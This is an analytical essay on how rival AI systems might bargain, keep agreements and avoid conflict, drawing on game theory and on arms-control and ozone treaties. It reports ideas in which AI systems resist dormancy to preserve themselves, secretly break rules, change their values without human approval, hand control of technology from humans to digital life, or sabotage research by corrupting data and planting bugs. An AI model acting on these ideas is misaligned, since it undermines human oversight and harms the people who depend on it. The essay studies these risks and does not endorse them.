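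In general, A should accept with a probability below

(F − d)/(D − d),

where F is what B would get from the fair deal, D is what B demands, and d is what B would get if they fought. If a fight would also destroy equipment worth 100 units to B, then d is −100, and A can accept the offer of 40 almost 94 percent of the time. The worse a fight would be for B, the less often A has to refuse.

If B sincerely believes that 60 is its fair share, it need not treat a refusal as an attack, but the two systems still lose a sixth of the electricity on average. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post suggested that each side should get what the *other* considers fair for it. A would get 40 and B would get 50, and only 10 units would be wasted. Other commenters objected that B could then claim that A deserves just 10 without losing anything itself.

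Random refusal discourages a high demand only if B knows A's policy before committing. A also has to know roughly how much B would lose in a fight. The method does not determine what is fair. If A thinks it deserves 90, it will accept an even split less than 20 percent of the time, and its policy amounts to an aggressive demand.

### Making failure less costly

A *safe Pareto improvement* (SPI) reduces the damage if bargaining fails, without requiring the parties to settle their disagreement about shares. Let p stand for the strategies the parties would otherwise use and U(p) for their payoffs. DiGiovanni and colleagues define an SPI as a change f to those strategies such that U(f(p)) is at least as high as U(p) for every party under every p, and higher for at least one party under some p. The parties therefore do not have to predict how the original bargaining would have gone.

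According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld proposed an early form of the idea in unpublished work in 2016. In 2022 he and Vincent Conitzer published a formal theory for parties that bargain through delegates.

Suppose that A and B each send a delegate, which can either insist on 60 units or yield.

| | B's delegate insists | B's delegate yields |
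|---|---|---|
| **A's delegate insists** | 0, 0 | 60, 40 |
| **A's delegate yields** | 40, 60 | 50, 50 |

This game has an equilibrium in which each delegate yields 80 percent of the time. They clash in 4 percent of cases, and each owner gets 48 on average. Suppose the owners agree to replace sabotage with a limited contest that would leave each of them with 30. If the delegates take this into account, they have less reason to avoid a clash, and in the corresponding equilibrium each yields only half the time. Clashes are less harmful but rise to 25 percent of cases, and each owner's average falls to 45.

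The owners can avoid this by telling the delegates to bargain as though a clash would still leave both with nothing. The delegates then yield as often as before, but a clash now leaves each owner with 30, so the average rises to 49.2. The owners do not need to know the 80 percent figure. Whatever the delegates do, neither owner is worse off than before. DiGiovanni and colleagues mention a similar arrangement for war, in which the delegates accept a lottery that gives A the disputed territory with the probability that A would have won.

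A *surrogate goal* can protect one side from threats in the same way. Suppose B threatens to sabotage A's cooling plant unless A hands over 20 units. A's delegate gives in 70 percent of the time. If it refuses, B carries out the sabotage, which costs A 50 and B 5. A could instead give its delegate, in advance, the goal of stopping B from switching off some of B's own spare machines, and make it care about this as much as about the cooling plant. Switching off the machines costs B only 4, so B threatens to do that instead. A's average loss falls from 29 to 14, while B's average gain rises from 12.5 to 12.8.

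*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) applies this idea to agents built on language models. The aim is for the agent to respond to threats against the surrogate goal as it does to ordinary threats, without changing its response to ordinary threats. If that response changed, A could suffer when B ignored the surrogate goal. B must also believe that the surrogate goal is real, since it would not threaten something that A's delegate did not care about.

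SPIs also create a risk of *moral hazard*, in which protection against harm encourages recklessness. If A expects clashes to be mild, it may tell its delegate to insist more often, and B will then not want to join the arrangement. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that a party should make the same demands as it would if the other side had not joined. A stricter version would require the demands the party would have made if it had known in advance that the other would not join. It is unclear which condition is needed.

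Another gap is that an SPI may be better than one way of bargaining but not every alternative. In the table, if A can bind its delegate to insist and B's delegate learns of this in time, A gets 60, more than the 49.2 it would expect from the SPI. Committing first can therefore still be tempting.

More recent theory has widened the range of possible arrangements. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025), Sauerberg and Oesterheld study promises that others can check afterwards. They assume that delegates play games in corresponding ways when the games are *isomorphic*, meaning that they have the same strategic structure under different labels. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes a later version, published by the two in 2026, in which the owners choose a *token game* for the delegates to play and a rule that turns its result into an outcome of the real dispute.

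### Agreeing after a clash

The parties still have to choose an SPI, and they may insist on different ones. DiGiovanni and colleagues address this with *renegotiation programs*.

1. Each program contains a default program that makes its ordinary demand, and it checks whether the other side also uses a renegotiation program. If not, it runs its default.
2. If both renegotiate, they work out what would happen if their defaults met.
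3. If the defaults would clash, each program announces a set of outcomes it would accept instead, all at least as good for both sides as the clash.
4. If the sets overlap, the programs use a shared rule to choose an outcome that both accept. If not, the clash goes ahead.

A match is more likely when each side announces a set of outcomes than when each proposes only one. Each side can also make its set depend on the other's program, so it can offer a poor fallback only where nothing better is available. Both sides must use the same selection rule, but DiGiovanni and colleagues show that neither has a reason to prefer one rule to another.

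The guarantee is that each party gets at least the lowest payoff it could have in any efficient outcome, which is 40 in the delegates' game. If both delegates insist, A can offer to accept any outcome that gives B exactly 40 and A at least 40. B would get no more than by yielding, so the offer does not reward B for insisting. If B makes the matching offer, the only outcome both accept gives each of them 40, and they avoid a clash that would leave them with nothing. This outcome wastes 20 units, but no higher payoffs are certain.

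The guarantee can also be very weak. If the parties may demand anything from 0 to 100, one efficient outcome gives A no electricity, so A's guaranteed payoff is zero. This guarantee helps A only if a fight would be worse than getting no electricity, for example because it would also destroy A's data center.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each party expects to do at least as well if it uses a program with this guarantee. The proof assumes that the parties can read each other's code, choose their programs independently, and do not expect others to punish them for being willing to renegotiate. In its 2026 agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk calls for more work on these assumptions. It also says that the published algorithm needs revision because it offers the fallback unconditionally, so the other side has little to lose by renegotiating more aggressively.

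### Adopting a remedy in time

All these remedies work best if both sides adopt them before they make their demands. A renegotiation program helps only if the other side has one too, and a surrogate goal may fail if A has already locked in its demands. Systems caught in a commitment race have the least time to prepare. A rule that kept every commitment revocable for a while would give them time to discover that their commitments conflict, but they would have to adopt it before the race began.

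The Center on Long-Term Risk expects capable AI systems to use SPIs by default, but worries that early systems or their developers could rule them out by accident. In one of its examples, a developer forbids an AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war left nobody able to give approval, the system could not adopt a surrogate goal. The center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system cannot consult people. It thinks this would add little risk, but people would have to trust the system to judge when the exception applied.

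The center has found that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about SPIs, though it describes this evidence as anecdotal. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes plans to test whether models act or reason in ways that would rule SPIs out.

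## What keeps an agreement in force over time

Two AI systems that cannot build a joint successor, or cannot verify one, need another reason to keep an agreement. The oldest proposed reason is that they will have to deal with each other again.

### Punishment in repeated dealings

Suppose A and B play the Prisoner's Dilemma many times without knowing which round will be the last. The *discount factor* δ is what a payoff in the next round is worth compared with the same payoff now. It is below 1 if the players are impatient or if the game might end. Both players use *grim trigger*, a strategy that cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever. As before, T is the temptation (5), R the reward (3) and P the punishment (1).

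A player who keeps cooperating gets R in every round, which is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. A player who defects gets T once and P from then on, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With these payoffs, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. If δ is 0.9, cooperation is worth 30 and defection 14. If δ is 0.4, cooperation is worth 5 and defection about 5.7, so the agreement fails. For perfectly patient players, the agreement holds as long as each round has at least an even chance of being followed by another.

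If both know which round is the last, the deterrent disappears. Neither can punish a defection in the final round, so both defect there. They then have no future cooperation to protect in the round before, so both defect there too, and so on back to the first round. A larger payoff from betrayal also weakens deterrence. If one betrayal were worth 50 instead of 5, the threshold for δ would rise to 47/49, or about 0.96. If the betrayal destroyed the victim, no value of δ would be high enough to deter it.

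As in program games, sufficiently patient players in a repeated game can sustain nearly any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than its minimax value. Repetition therefore helps a deal last but does not make it fair.

Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two computer tournaments in which programs that people had submitted played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against each other. Tit for tat, the simplest entry, won both. It can never score more than its opponent in a match, but it did well overall because it earned high scores with other cooperative programs and stopped cooperating with those that exploited it. In the first tournament, grim trigger scored lowest among the programs that never defected first. These rankings depended on which programs were entered, so they are evidence that conditional cooperation can do well, but not that tit for tat is always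 best.

### Mistakes and hidden cheating

Axelrod's programs observed every move correctly. If one tit-for-tat player misreads a single move, the two take turns retaliating, and each averages 2.5 points per round instead of 3. A second mistake can lock them into mutual defection. Over a very long game, even rare mistakes bring the average down to 2.25, the same as if both players chose their moves by tossing coins. Grim trigger is more fragile because a single mistake ends cooperation for good. If one round in a hundred contains a mistake, this happens after about a hundred rounds.

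Forgiveness repairs much of the damage from mistakes. A version of tit for tat that overlooks 30 percent of defections soon returns to cooperation after a mistake. An opponent that always defects averages only 2.2 points per round against it. But a system that knows its rival is forgiving can cheat occasionally and claim it was an error.

Cheating may also go unnoticed. Suppose that B secretly draws extra power, and A discovers it with probability q in each round. With the usual payoffs, grim trigger deters B only if q is at least (1 − δ)/δ. A therefore has to detect about 11 percent of B's thefts if δ is 0.9, and about 67 percent if δ is 0.6. The more patient the parties are, the less monitoring they need.

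An automatic response makes punishment more certain, but it also acts on false alarms. Hammond and colleagues describe a US missile defense system that shot down a British plane in 2003, killing both people on board. The operators had one minute to override the system and chose to trust it. An agreement between AI systems that triggered sabotage at the first sign of a breach could fail in the same way.

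### Parties that can be copied or discarded

Punishment works only if it reaches the party that cheated. Hammond and colleagues expect AI agents to inspire little trust by default, partly because whoever deploys them can easily create and destroy them. If B could freely return under a new name each time it cheated, it could get 5 in every round.

One defense is to put newcomers on probation. Suppose everyone defects against a new name for its first few rounds. If B cheats and starts again under a new name, it gains 2 now and loses 2 in each round of probation. If δ is 0.9, B's discounted loss is only 1.8 with one round of probation but about 3.4 with two, which is enough to deter it. Honest newcomers, however, lose the same amount.

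Hammond and colleagues propose unique identifiers for agents, which would allow reputation systems like those of online marketplaces. What an identifier should attach to is less clear. Any further training changes a system's weights, so a fingerprint of the weights would soon be out of date. An identifier for the owner or the data center would last longer, because owners and data centers are harder to replace than programs. A system might also build a reputation for ruthlessness by carrying out threats even when this leaves it worse off, so that others believe its next threat. Hammond and colleagues think this may seldom work, because the system has to absorb the losses and escape later punishment.

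Copying makes it unclear who is responsible for a breach. If B runs a thousand copies of itself and one of them steals power, the others could disown it. A could hold all of them responsible, which would give the copies a reason to watch each other. But then a third party could wreck the agreement by hijacking a single copy.

A's memory matters too. If A's developers restore it from an old backup, A may no longer know that B cheated, unless it kept a record that neither B nor the restoration could change. But erasing memories can also support trust. Hammond and colleagues point out that an AI system could commit to deleting secrets it learned from another, whereas people cannot reliably forget.

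### Speed and sudden gains in power

AI systems may deal with each other much more often than people do, which makes cooperation easier to sustain. If B cares half as much about a payoff a year from now as about one today, the discount factor δ is 0.5 for yearly rounds but 0.998 for daily ones. B gains little from cheating for a day if retaliation starts the next morning.

A mistaken retaliation can set off others before anyone can step in. On May 6, 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later studies concluded that high-frequency trading programs contributed to the crash by exploiting temporary market imbalances, though they did not cause it. Trading stopped for a while, and Hammond and colleagues suggest similar pauses for AI systems, or an automatic return to earlier strategies when behavior goes outside set limits. But a pause delays punishment as well as escalation.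 If δ is 0.9, cheating becomes profitable once B can do it for seven rounds before A responds.

A sudden gain in capability could put one side beyond punishment. Let h be the probability that B makes such a breakthrough before the next round. B faces punishment only if the breakthrough does not come, so δ(1 − h) replaces δ in the condition for cooperation. The agreement survives if h is at most about 44 percent when δ is 0.9, or about 17 percent when δ is 0.6.

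An uncertain prospect of a breakthrough may therefore do little harm. A known date is much worse because it works like a known last round. It also gives A a motive to attack first, as any large shift in power does. Two systems that expected a new model to finish training on a particular day might stop cooperating well before then.

### More than two parties

When ten systems share the power station, they also have to decide which of them will punish a cheat. Suppose the punisher loses 2 units but prevents future cheating that would take 1 unit from each of the ten. The group gains 8 units overall, but a system that punishes alone ends up 1 unit worse off, so each would rather leave the job to another, which is called *free-riding* on enforcement. The systems could share the loss, take turns, or punish those who refuse to take part, but the last option requires them to track who responded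 to each breach as well as who committed it.

Newcomers can spread cooperation or destroy it. Suppose systems meet in random pairs, play a long series of rounds with δ at 0.9, and become more common if they score well. Grim trigger scores 30 against itself and 9 against a system that always defects. The defector scores 14 against grim trigger and 10 against another defector. Grim trigger does better on average once it makes up more than about 6 percent of the population, so a small group of conditional cooperators can take over a population of defectors.

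The threat of punishment that sustains an agreement can slowly weaken while nobody defects. During that time, systems that would punish a defector score the same as systems that always cooperate, so nothing preserves the willingness to punish. It may disappear by chance, a process called *drift*, or because developers remove it to save costs. A defector scores 50 against a system that always cooperates and 14 against one that uses grim trigger, while cooperators score 30 against each other. Defectors therefore start to spread once more than 44 percent of the population has stopped punishing. Until then, an observer who looked only at behavior would see no change. Hammond and colleagues call such abrupt shifts *phase transitions* and list the arrival of new agents among their possible causes.

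Selection can also favor rule-breakers directly. Developers, customers and regulators influence which AI systems people copy and which they abandon. If a system that secretly breaks the rules brings in more money, its owner may run more copies of it without knowing why it does so well. If such systems started at 1 percent of the population and grew 10 percent faster per month than honest ones, they would make up about half of it after four years. This could happen without anyone intending it, but only if the cheating stayed undetected.

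Whether cooperation lasts depends on which systems are competing. Hammond and colleagues report an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes (2024) in which language models played a repeated cooperation game over several generations. Later agents could inherit successful strategies. Groups of Claude agents stayed at roughly 80 to 90 percent cooperation, GPT-4 groups started near 70 percent and declined, and Gemini groups often fell below 60 percent. The models are now old and the game was simple, but the experiment shows that the same selection process can preserve cooperation in one population and erode it in another.

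### A society with a common goal

All these problems arise because each system wants something different. Hiroshi Yamakawa's 2019 paper on keeping peace among AI agents, reprinted in *Artificial Superintelligence*, starts with agents that all want the same thing. In its thought experiment, people send a group of AI agents to make another planet habitable. The agents have to be spread out and act independently so that each can react quickly to its surroundings and the group can survive losing members.

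Agents with a common goal still come into conflict, because each one breaks that goal down into smaller goals that suit its own body, task and location. One of these smaller goals is staying in working order. Over time the agents develop different local values and compete for resources. Yamakawa thinks they could live in peace if every agent believed that all the others had *socially acceptable* goals, meaning goals that contribute to the common one and do not conflict in practice with any other agent's. He names three barriers to this belief.

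1. **Communication.** Connections between agents can fail. A known theorem about distributed databases implies that a system that has to keep working when its parts lose contact must accept delays in sharing information.
2. **Comprehension.** Agents with different designs and experience may draw different conclusions from an identically worded goal.
3. **Computation.** Checking every goal against every other takes a lot of computing. A thousand agents with a hundred goals each would have about 5 billion pairs of goals to compare.

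Agents that are alike find it easier to trust each other, so they would tend to form uniform groups, and conflicts would arise between groups instead of within them. To address this, Yamakawa proposes a *distributed goal management system* that the agents run themselves. When two agents clash, a third judges whose goal contributes more to the common one, and both must comply. Agents also monitor each other's goals, and in an emergency they can suspend an action or temporarily shut an agent down before anyone has worked out who is right. Each agent gets a role that fits what it can understand.

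This argument depends mostly on the shared goal. If each player in the Prisoner's Dilemma wanted the highest total payoff, neither would be tempted to defect, because cooperating would produce a total of 6 instead of 5 against a cooperator, and 5 instead of 2 against a defector. Yamakawa also assumes that the agents never pretend, lie or betray. Under both assumptions, the remaining problems are misunderstanding and delay, and arbitration is a sensible way to handle those.

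Two systems built by rival companies would not meet these conditions. They would have no common goal by which an arbitrator could judge whether A or B would make better use of the electricity, and a ruling would bind the loser only if something enforced it. Partly shared goals would still help. If each player counted a gain to the other as worth one fifth of a gain to itself, the discount factor needed for cooperation would fall from 0.5 to about 0.37. Yamakawa's scheme is most convincing for agents with a single owner and least convincing for systems built by rivals, where self-alignment is hardest.

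In a later paper, Yamakawa argues that a digital society could be more stable than a human one. Living things reproduce exponentially, compete for what they need, and favor their own kind because they can't breed with any other. They also try to avoid death because it is irreversible. Digital beings could design offspring unlike themselves, exchange information more reliably, and save their state and restart later. Their society could keep members dormant until it needed them, and all of them would share the goal of survival.

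Dormancy would not necessarily remove an agent's motive for self-preservation, because a sleeping agent cannot pursue its goals and depends on others to wake it. In the 2019 paper, the society has no need to restart an agent that the others have forgotten and that can no longer serve them. An agent with its own plans would have good reason to resist being put to sleep on those terms. Members would also fight over which of them should run, since the survival of the society as a whole doesn't settle that.

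Being digital does not stop exponential growth, since a program can copy itself far faster than an animal can breed. Yamakawa writes that among living things, greedy groups overwhelm thrifty ones. The same would happen among programs unless the goal management system caught every variant that copied itself too much, so the society's restraint depends on enforcement. One reader of the paper worried that harsh economic competition could also push digital beings to sacrifice their values for efficiency.

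Advanced systems might come to share a goal without anyone giving them one. In *Proposing a Vision for the "Necessary Alliance for Intelligence Advancement"*, Yamakawa (2025) hypothesizes that advanced AI may converge on benevolent values under certain conditions. If that were true, rival systems could meet the premise of the 2019 argument after all. Much depends on whether this hypothesis is true, because Yamakawa and Matsuo, in *Life revolution scenario*, propose transferring control of technology from humans to a society of digital life.

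### Whether an AI would build its own superior

Agreements would last longer if no party could suddenly surpass the others in ability. The legal scholar Peter Salib argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that an AI able to improve itself would often have strong reasons not to, because a more capable successor with different goals would threaten it, just as a misaligned AI threatens people. Many writers instead expect such an AI to improve itself repeatedly, since greater ability helps with almost any goal.

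Suppose developers trained an AI by rewarding it for making paperclips, and it then trained a successor on the same reward. If the reward counts only the paperclips each system makes itself, the AI has created a stronger competitor. Having the two share one reward does not solve the problem, because an AI may not care about the reward that shaped it. It may have come to value something that went along with the reward in training, such as bending metal. The successor might find that casting paperclips is more efficient and come to value that instead, which would be a disaster to the original. The original could not just copy its real goals into the successor, because they are spread across billions of numbers that nobody knows how to read.

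The AI's behavior depends on the order in which it becomes able to improve itself, recognize the risk, and align a successor with its own goals.

| Order of abilities | What the AI does | Salib's first estimate of the danger to people |
|---|---|---|
| Improve, recognize risk, align | Improves at first, then pauses until it can align a successor | Moderate |
| Improve, align, recognize risk | Improves without a pause | High |
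| Recognize risk, improve, align | Waits until it can align a successor | Low |
| Recognize risk, align, improve | Waits until it can do both | Low |
| Align, recognize risk, improve | Improves as soon as it can | High |
| Align, improve, recognize risk | Improves as soon as it can | High |

Salib considers the third order by far the most likely. To recognize the risk, an AI must know that it has goals and that a stronger system might have others. To improve itself, it also needs expertise in machine learning. Aligning a successor is harder still, because there seem to be many more ways to build a capable system than one that is both capable and aligned. If alignment turned out to be the easier task, people would probably solve it soon themselves, so he thinks the orders that look most dangerous would arise mainly in a fairly safe world. He predicts that progress will level off for a time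 when AI reaches roughly human ability, at least if the decision is left to the AI systems.

Fear of building a misaligned successor would not be enough to restrain a system with rivals. Suppose system A values its present position at 3, an aligned successor at 10, and a misaligned one at 0. A should build the successor only if it is more than 30 percent confident of aligning it. If A expects its rival B to build one first, leaving A with a position worth only 1, that threshold falls to 10 percent.

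An agreement not to build successors could remove this pressure. Salib suggests that this may be a Stag Hunt, in which every party would prefer that nobody build a successor but will build one if the others do. He expects AI systems to manage such an agreement better than people, because they might read each other's code, might be copies of one another, and would at first be few in number. A shared fear of successors would also give rivals a common interest even if they had no common goal. The agreement would still need monitoring, and a training run in a hidden data center would be hard to detect and could put the cheater beyond punishment.

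The argument is weakened by the possibility that an AI could become more powerful without changing its goals, for example by using faster chips, adding specialized tools, or running copies that shut down after finishing their task. Salib answers that better hardware might require something as conspicuous as a new chip factory, that a large increase in speed could itself change an AI's priorities, and that copies may compete if each wants credit for its own work. These answers fit some cases, but an AI that rented more computers would not need a factory, and the added power might be enough to upset a balance of power.

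*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, an online essay, takes the opposite view, predicting that AI systems will probably improve themselves once they can, since being smarter helps with almost any aim. It suggests that they might learn to understand their own weights or design a more comprehensible kind of AI. Salib could accept much of this, because a system that understood itself that well might also be able to align its successor. The disagreement is then about how long the period of caution would last.

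Selection could shorten that period. If only some systems care about preserving their goals, the others will improve themselves first and may soon be the strongest. An agreement among the cautious systems would therefore have to restrain the others too. Salib's evidence that AI can recognize the danger is also modest. GPT-4 could explain the risk and apply it to AI systems that build other AI systems, but a model can explain a danger without acting on it.

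Salib concedes that human developers could push AI past human ability whatever the existing systems prefer, and that the systems' agreement might break down as new ones arrived. *From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops* (2026), a survey of research on self-improving AI, found that the number of papers in its initial search grew from single digits per quarter in early 2024 to roughly 500 in the second quarter of 2026. Salib suggests that the existing systems might try to stop such research by corrupting data, planting bugs or damaging hardware, in which case their agreement to hold back would become an agreement to work against people.

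## What the record of human states shows, and how far it carries over

No court or police would enforce an agreement among powerful AI systems. States are already in this situation, which political scientists call *anarchy*. They have made, kept and broken agreements for centuries, so their record is the closest available evidence of how well the remedies for conflict work among powerful agents.

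Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979) is the best-known modern statement of *realism*. Waltz argued that a state in anarchy has to look after its own survival because nobody else is obliged to, and that this limits cooperation even when every state would gain. If a deal gave A three units and B one, B might refuse, since A could later turn its larger gain into weapons. States also avoid depending on each other for things they need. On this view, agreements reflect the balance of power and end when it changes.

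Robert Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984) accepts that states are self-interested and have no ruler, but reaches a more hopeful conclusion, known as *institutionalism*. Standing rules and organizations make each new deal easier to negotiate and reveal who is complying. They also link issues, so cheating on one deal puts others at risk. States may therefore keep following the rules after the dominant state that created them has declined. As in repeated games, cooperation needs monitoring and the expectation of future dealings, and institutions provide both.

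The two schools disagree about whether agreements change what states do or only record what they would have done anyway. Compliance alone cannot settle this. In 1996 George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom pointed out that states may keep most of their treaties because most treaties require little of them.

### First strikes and ceasefires

On June 28, 1914, a Bosnian Serb nationalist shot the heir to the throne of Austria-Hungary. Europe's five leading powers were at war 37 days later. Germany planned to defeat France in about six weeks, before Russia could bring its whole army into position. Once Russia ordered general mobilization on July 30, each day Germany waited made the plan less likely to work. Germany gave Russia 12 hours to stop mobilizing and declared war on August 1.

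There were also other obstacles to agreement. Russia was due to finish a large expansion of its army by 1917, so some German generals preferred a war in 1914 to one a few years later. German leaders also hoped that Britain would stay out, and the British cabinet was undecided until the last days. Historians still dispute how much each factor mattered, and some think German leaders wanted the war. The crisis is good evidence that these pressures can combine, but we can't tell from it which of them was decisive.

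Fear of being attacked first seldom starts a war by itself. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter counted only three clear cases since 1816: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War, and the Arab-Israeli war of 1967. States may be cautious because a first strike rarely disarms the victim and usually loses the attacker support abroad. An AI system that could disable its rival's data centers within hours would have less reason for caution.

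Ceasefires are a useful comparison with 1914 because the two sides have just been fighting and each has good reason to expect another attack. In *Scraps of Paper*, Fortna (2003) studied how long peace lasts after a war. She used hazard analysis, which estimates the risk that fighting will resume at a given moment if peace has held until then. She controlled for other influences, including how decisive the victory was, how destructive the war was and how strong each side was. Peace lasted longer under stronger agreements. The provisions that mattered included demilitarized zones, explicit guarantees by outside powers, peacekeepers, and joint commissions for settling disputes.

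*Interstate Peacekeeping* (Fortna, 2004) found that the presence of peacekeepers significantly improved the chances of lasting peace, after accounting for the fact that they tend to go where peace is most fragile. The raw figures alone would suggest the opposite. International personnel have gone to almost three-quarters of the pairs of states that have fought each other since the Second World War. Over half of those pairs eventually fought again, a higher share than among the pairs that received no peacekeepers.

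Peacekeepers are too few and too lightly armed to stop an army, so they must prevent war in other ways. They can spot preparations for a surprise attack. They can establish who fired first, which lets a state retaliate without looking like the aggressor and makes it harder for an aggressor to pose as the victim. When soldiers stray across the line, a government can complain to the peacekeepers instead of having to ignore the incident or shoot back. Agreeing to let peacekeepers in also signals peaceful intent, since a state planning another attack has more to lose from being observed.

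These findings favor Keohane over Waltz, but only up to a point, because a statistical model can adjust only for measured differences, and states that accept strong terms may want peace more than the data show. Suzanne Werner's research, which Fortna discusses, identified later changes in relative strength as the most important cause of renewed war. Werner also found that enforcement by outsiders was associated with more renewed wars, though she acknowledged that outsiders may choose the hardest cases. For two AI systems, the equivalents of a ceasefire line are fairly modest: a neutral log of what each did, a channel for complaints, and some distance between each system and the other's critical equipment.

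### Weapons treaties with and without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in 1972 and in force from March 1975, banned a whole class of weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union was one of its three official custodians. *A Historical Review of Military Medical Strategies for Fighting Infectious Diseases* recounts that in 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the Soviet biological weapons program had continued since the treaty began. Shortly before the treaty took effect, the Soviet Union had started a new program, code-named FERMENT, to make weapons with recombinant DNA, according to *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*.

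Outsiders had clues about the Soviet biological weapons program but no proof. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Firmer evidence came from people who had worked in the program, including Kanatjan Alibekov, a former senior official of Biopreparat, the agency that ran much of it. *Nuclear blindness*, an overview of the Soviet and Iraqi programs, describes how the United States and Britain were still challenging Russia about the program in 1993. Alibekov later wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too, until he visited their former weapons sites in 1991. If his superiors believed the same, the Soviet government may have been playing something closer to a Stag Hunt than a Prisoner's Dilemma, and inspections could have reassured it about the Americans as well as exposing its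 own program.

The lack of inspections also hurts states that obey the treaty, because they have no accepted way to prove their compliance. *The Covid19 pandemic in the nexus of biological weapons control* reports that the United States still questions whether Russia and China have ended their old programs, and that Russia accuses the United States of forbidden research in foreign laboratories. Adding inspectors would be difficult, since equipment that grows microbes for vaccines can also grow them for weapons. In 2001 the United States withdrew its support for a draft inspection system. According to *The bioscience revolution & the biological weapons threat*, one reason was that American officials thought the system would create a false belief that an international body could detect a weapons program.

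Missiles are easier to count. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. By 1991 they had destroyed 1,846 Soviet and 846 American missiles, 2,692 in all. Each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year at first, and each posted inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants for up to 13 years. The inspections ended in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of building a banned missile, which Russia denied, and left the treaty in 2019.

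The New START treaty of 2010 limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It allowed each side up to 18 on-site inspections a year, and the two carried out more than 300 in total. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but promised to respect the limits. The treaty expired on February 5, 2026, leaving the two largest arsenals without binding limits for the first time in more than half a century (Los Angeles Times, *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends*, 2026). Between 2023 and 2026, both governments said they were keeping to the limits (Fox News, *No limits, no inspections*, 2026). Satellites and other intelligence gave each some idea of what the other was doing, and neither may have had much to gain from a sudden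 build-up.

New START has no successor because the nuclear powers disagreed over which countries a new treaty should cover, not because they lacked information about each other. Russia offered to keep the limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Trump wanted a treaty that included China, whose arsenal had grown from about 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600, according to the Los Angeles Times in *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). China refuses because the United States and Russia have far more warheads, about 4,000 each, and Russia wants any wider deal to cover Britain and France. At a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, the American, Chinese and Russian leaders promised to discuss nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, the Korea Times reported in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration'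 from unprecedented summit* (2026).

Inspection therefore let two rivals trust an agreement they both wanted, but it could not keep the agreement attractive once a third power was rising. AI systems would resemble both missiles and biological weapons. A large data center is as hard to hide as a missile base, but the purpose of a program running inside it is as hard to determine as that of a vat of microbes, since the same program could manage a power grid or attack one.

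### Ozone and climate

In 1985 scientists reported an unexpected loss of ozone over Antarctica. Ozone shields life from most ultraviolet light, and within two years governments had negotiated the Montreal Protocol to phase out the chemicals responsible. They did so although, according to *Learning from the Montreal Protocol*, industries in the United States alone worth more than $350 billion in today's money relied on those chemicals. By 2021 world consumption of them had fallen to 1.35 percent of its 1986 level, according to *Grouping strategies for assessing and managing persistent and mobile substances*.

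Climate agreements have struggled with what looks like the same problem, in which each country benefits when all of them cut emissions but would rather leave the cuts to others. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets only for richer countries. The United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew. *Pessimism and Optimism in the Debate on Climate Change* cites a verdict that Kyoto was "a largely ineffective treaty" and notes that global emissions have risen despite all the conferences.

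Some of the difference comes from the problems themselves. Ozone loss had a simple cause and a frightening result, skin cancer, and industry could find reasonable substitutes for the harmful chemicals. Fossil fuels are much harder to replace. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* adds that the benefits of acting on ozone exceeded the costs for most countries, and that some influential states had reason to act even if others did nothing. Downs and his co-authors could therefore count Montreal as an easy case.

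But the treaty's design also changed the incentives. Members threatened to restrict trade with countries that stayed out, and *Earth stewardship* gives this as part of the reason for the treaty's success. In the usual Prisoner's Dilemma, a player gets 5 by defecting against a cooperator and 3 by cooperating with one. If cooperators refuse to trade with defectors, and this reduces a defector's payoff by 3, defecting against a cooperator brings only 2. Two defectors can still trade with each other and get 1 each. The game is then a Stag Hunt, in which each player should cooperate if it is more than 50 percent confident that the other will.

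The negotiators also reduced the risk of going first. The protocol would take effect only after at least 11 countries, together accounting for two-thirds of world consumption in 1986, had ratified it. This was a legal version of the conditional commitments that program games make possible. From 1990, a fund paid poorer countries to make the change. Climate negotiators have had less success linking emissions to trade, although the economist William Nordhaus has proposed a "climate club" whose members would give each other trade benefits denied to outsiders.

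Cheating on the ozone treaty was also hard to hide, because anyone with the right instruments can measure the air. Solomon, Alcamo and Ravishankara (2020), in *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy*, warn that unexpected new emissions of several banned chemicals were undermining the treaty's success. Scientists traced much of the new emissions of one chemical to eastern China, and those emissions then fell sharply. Two AI systems sharing a power station could similarly detect theft by measuring the total current leaving the station, without inspecting each other's code.

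### Consulting and pooling power

After defeating Napoleon in 1815, the great powers agreed to settle European disputes by consulting one another, an arrangement known as the Concert of Europe. For almost four decades they did not fight each other. They relied on periodic meetings and a shared fear of another long war, and had no permanent organization, inspectors or joint army. Britain soon refused to help the others put down revolutions, and the revolutions of 1848 forced some of the statesmen who had built the system out of office. In 1854 Britain and France went to war with Russia over its pressure on the Ottoman Empire. The powers continued to hold conferences after that, but Germany declined the one Britain proposed in July 1914.

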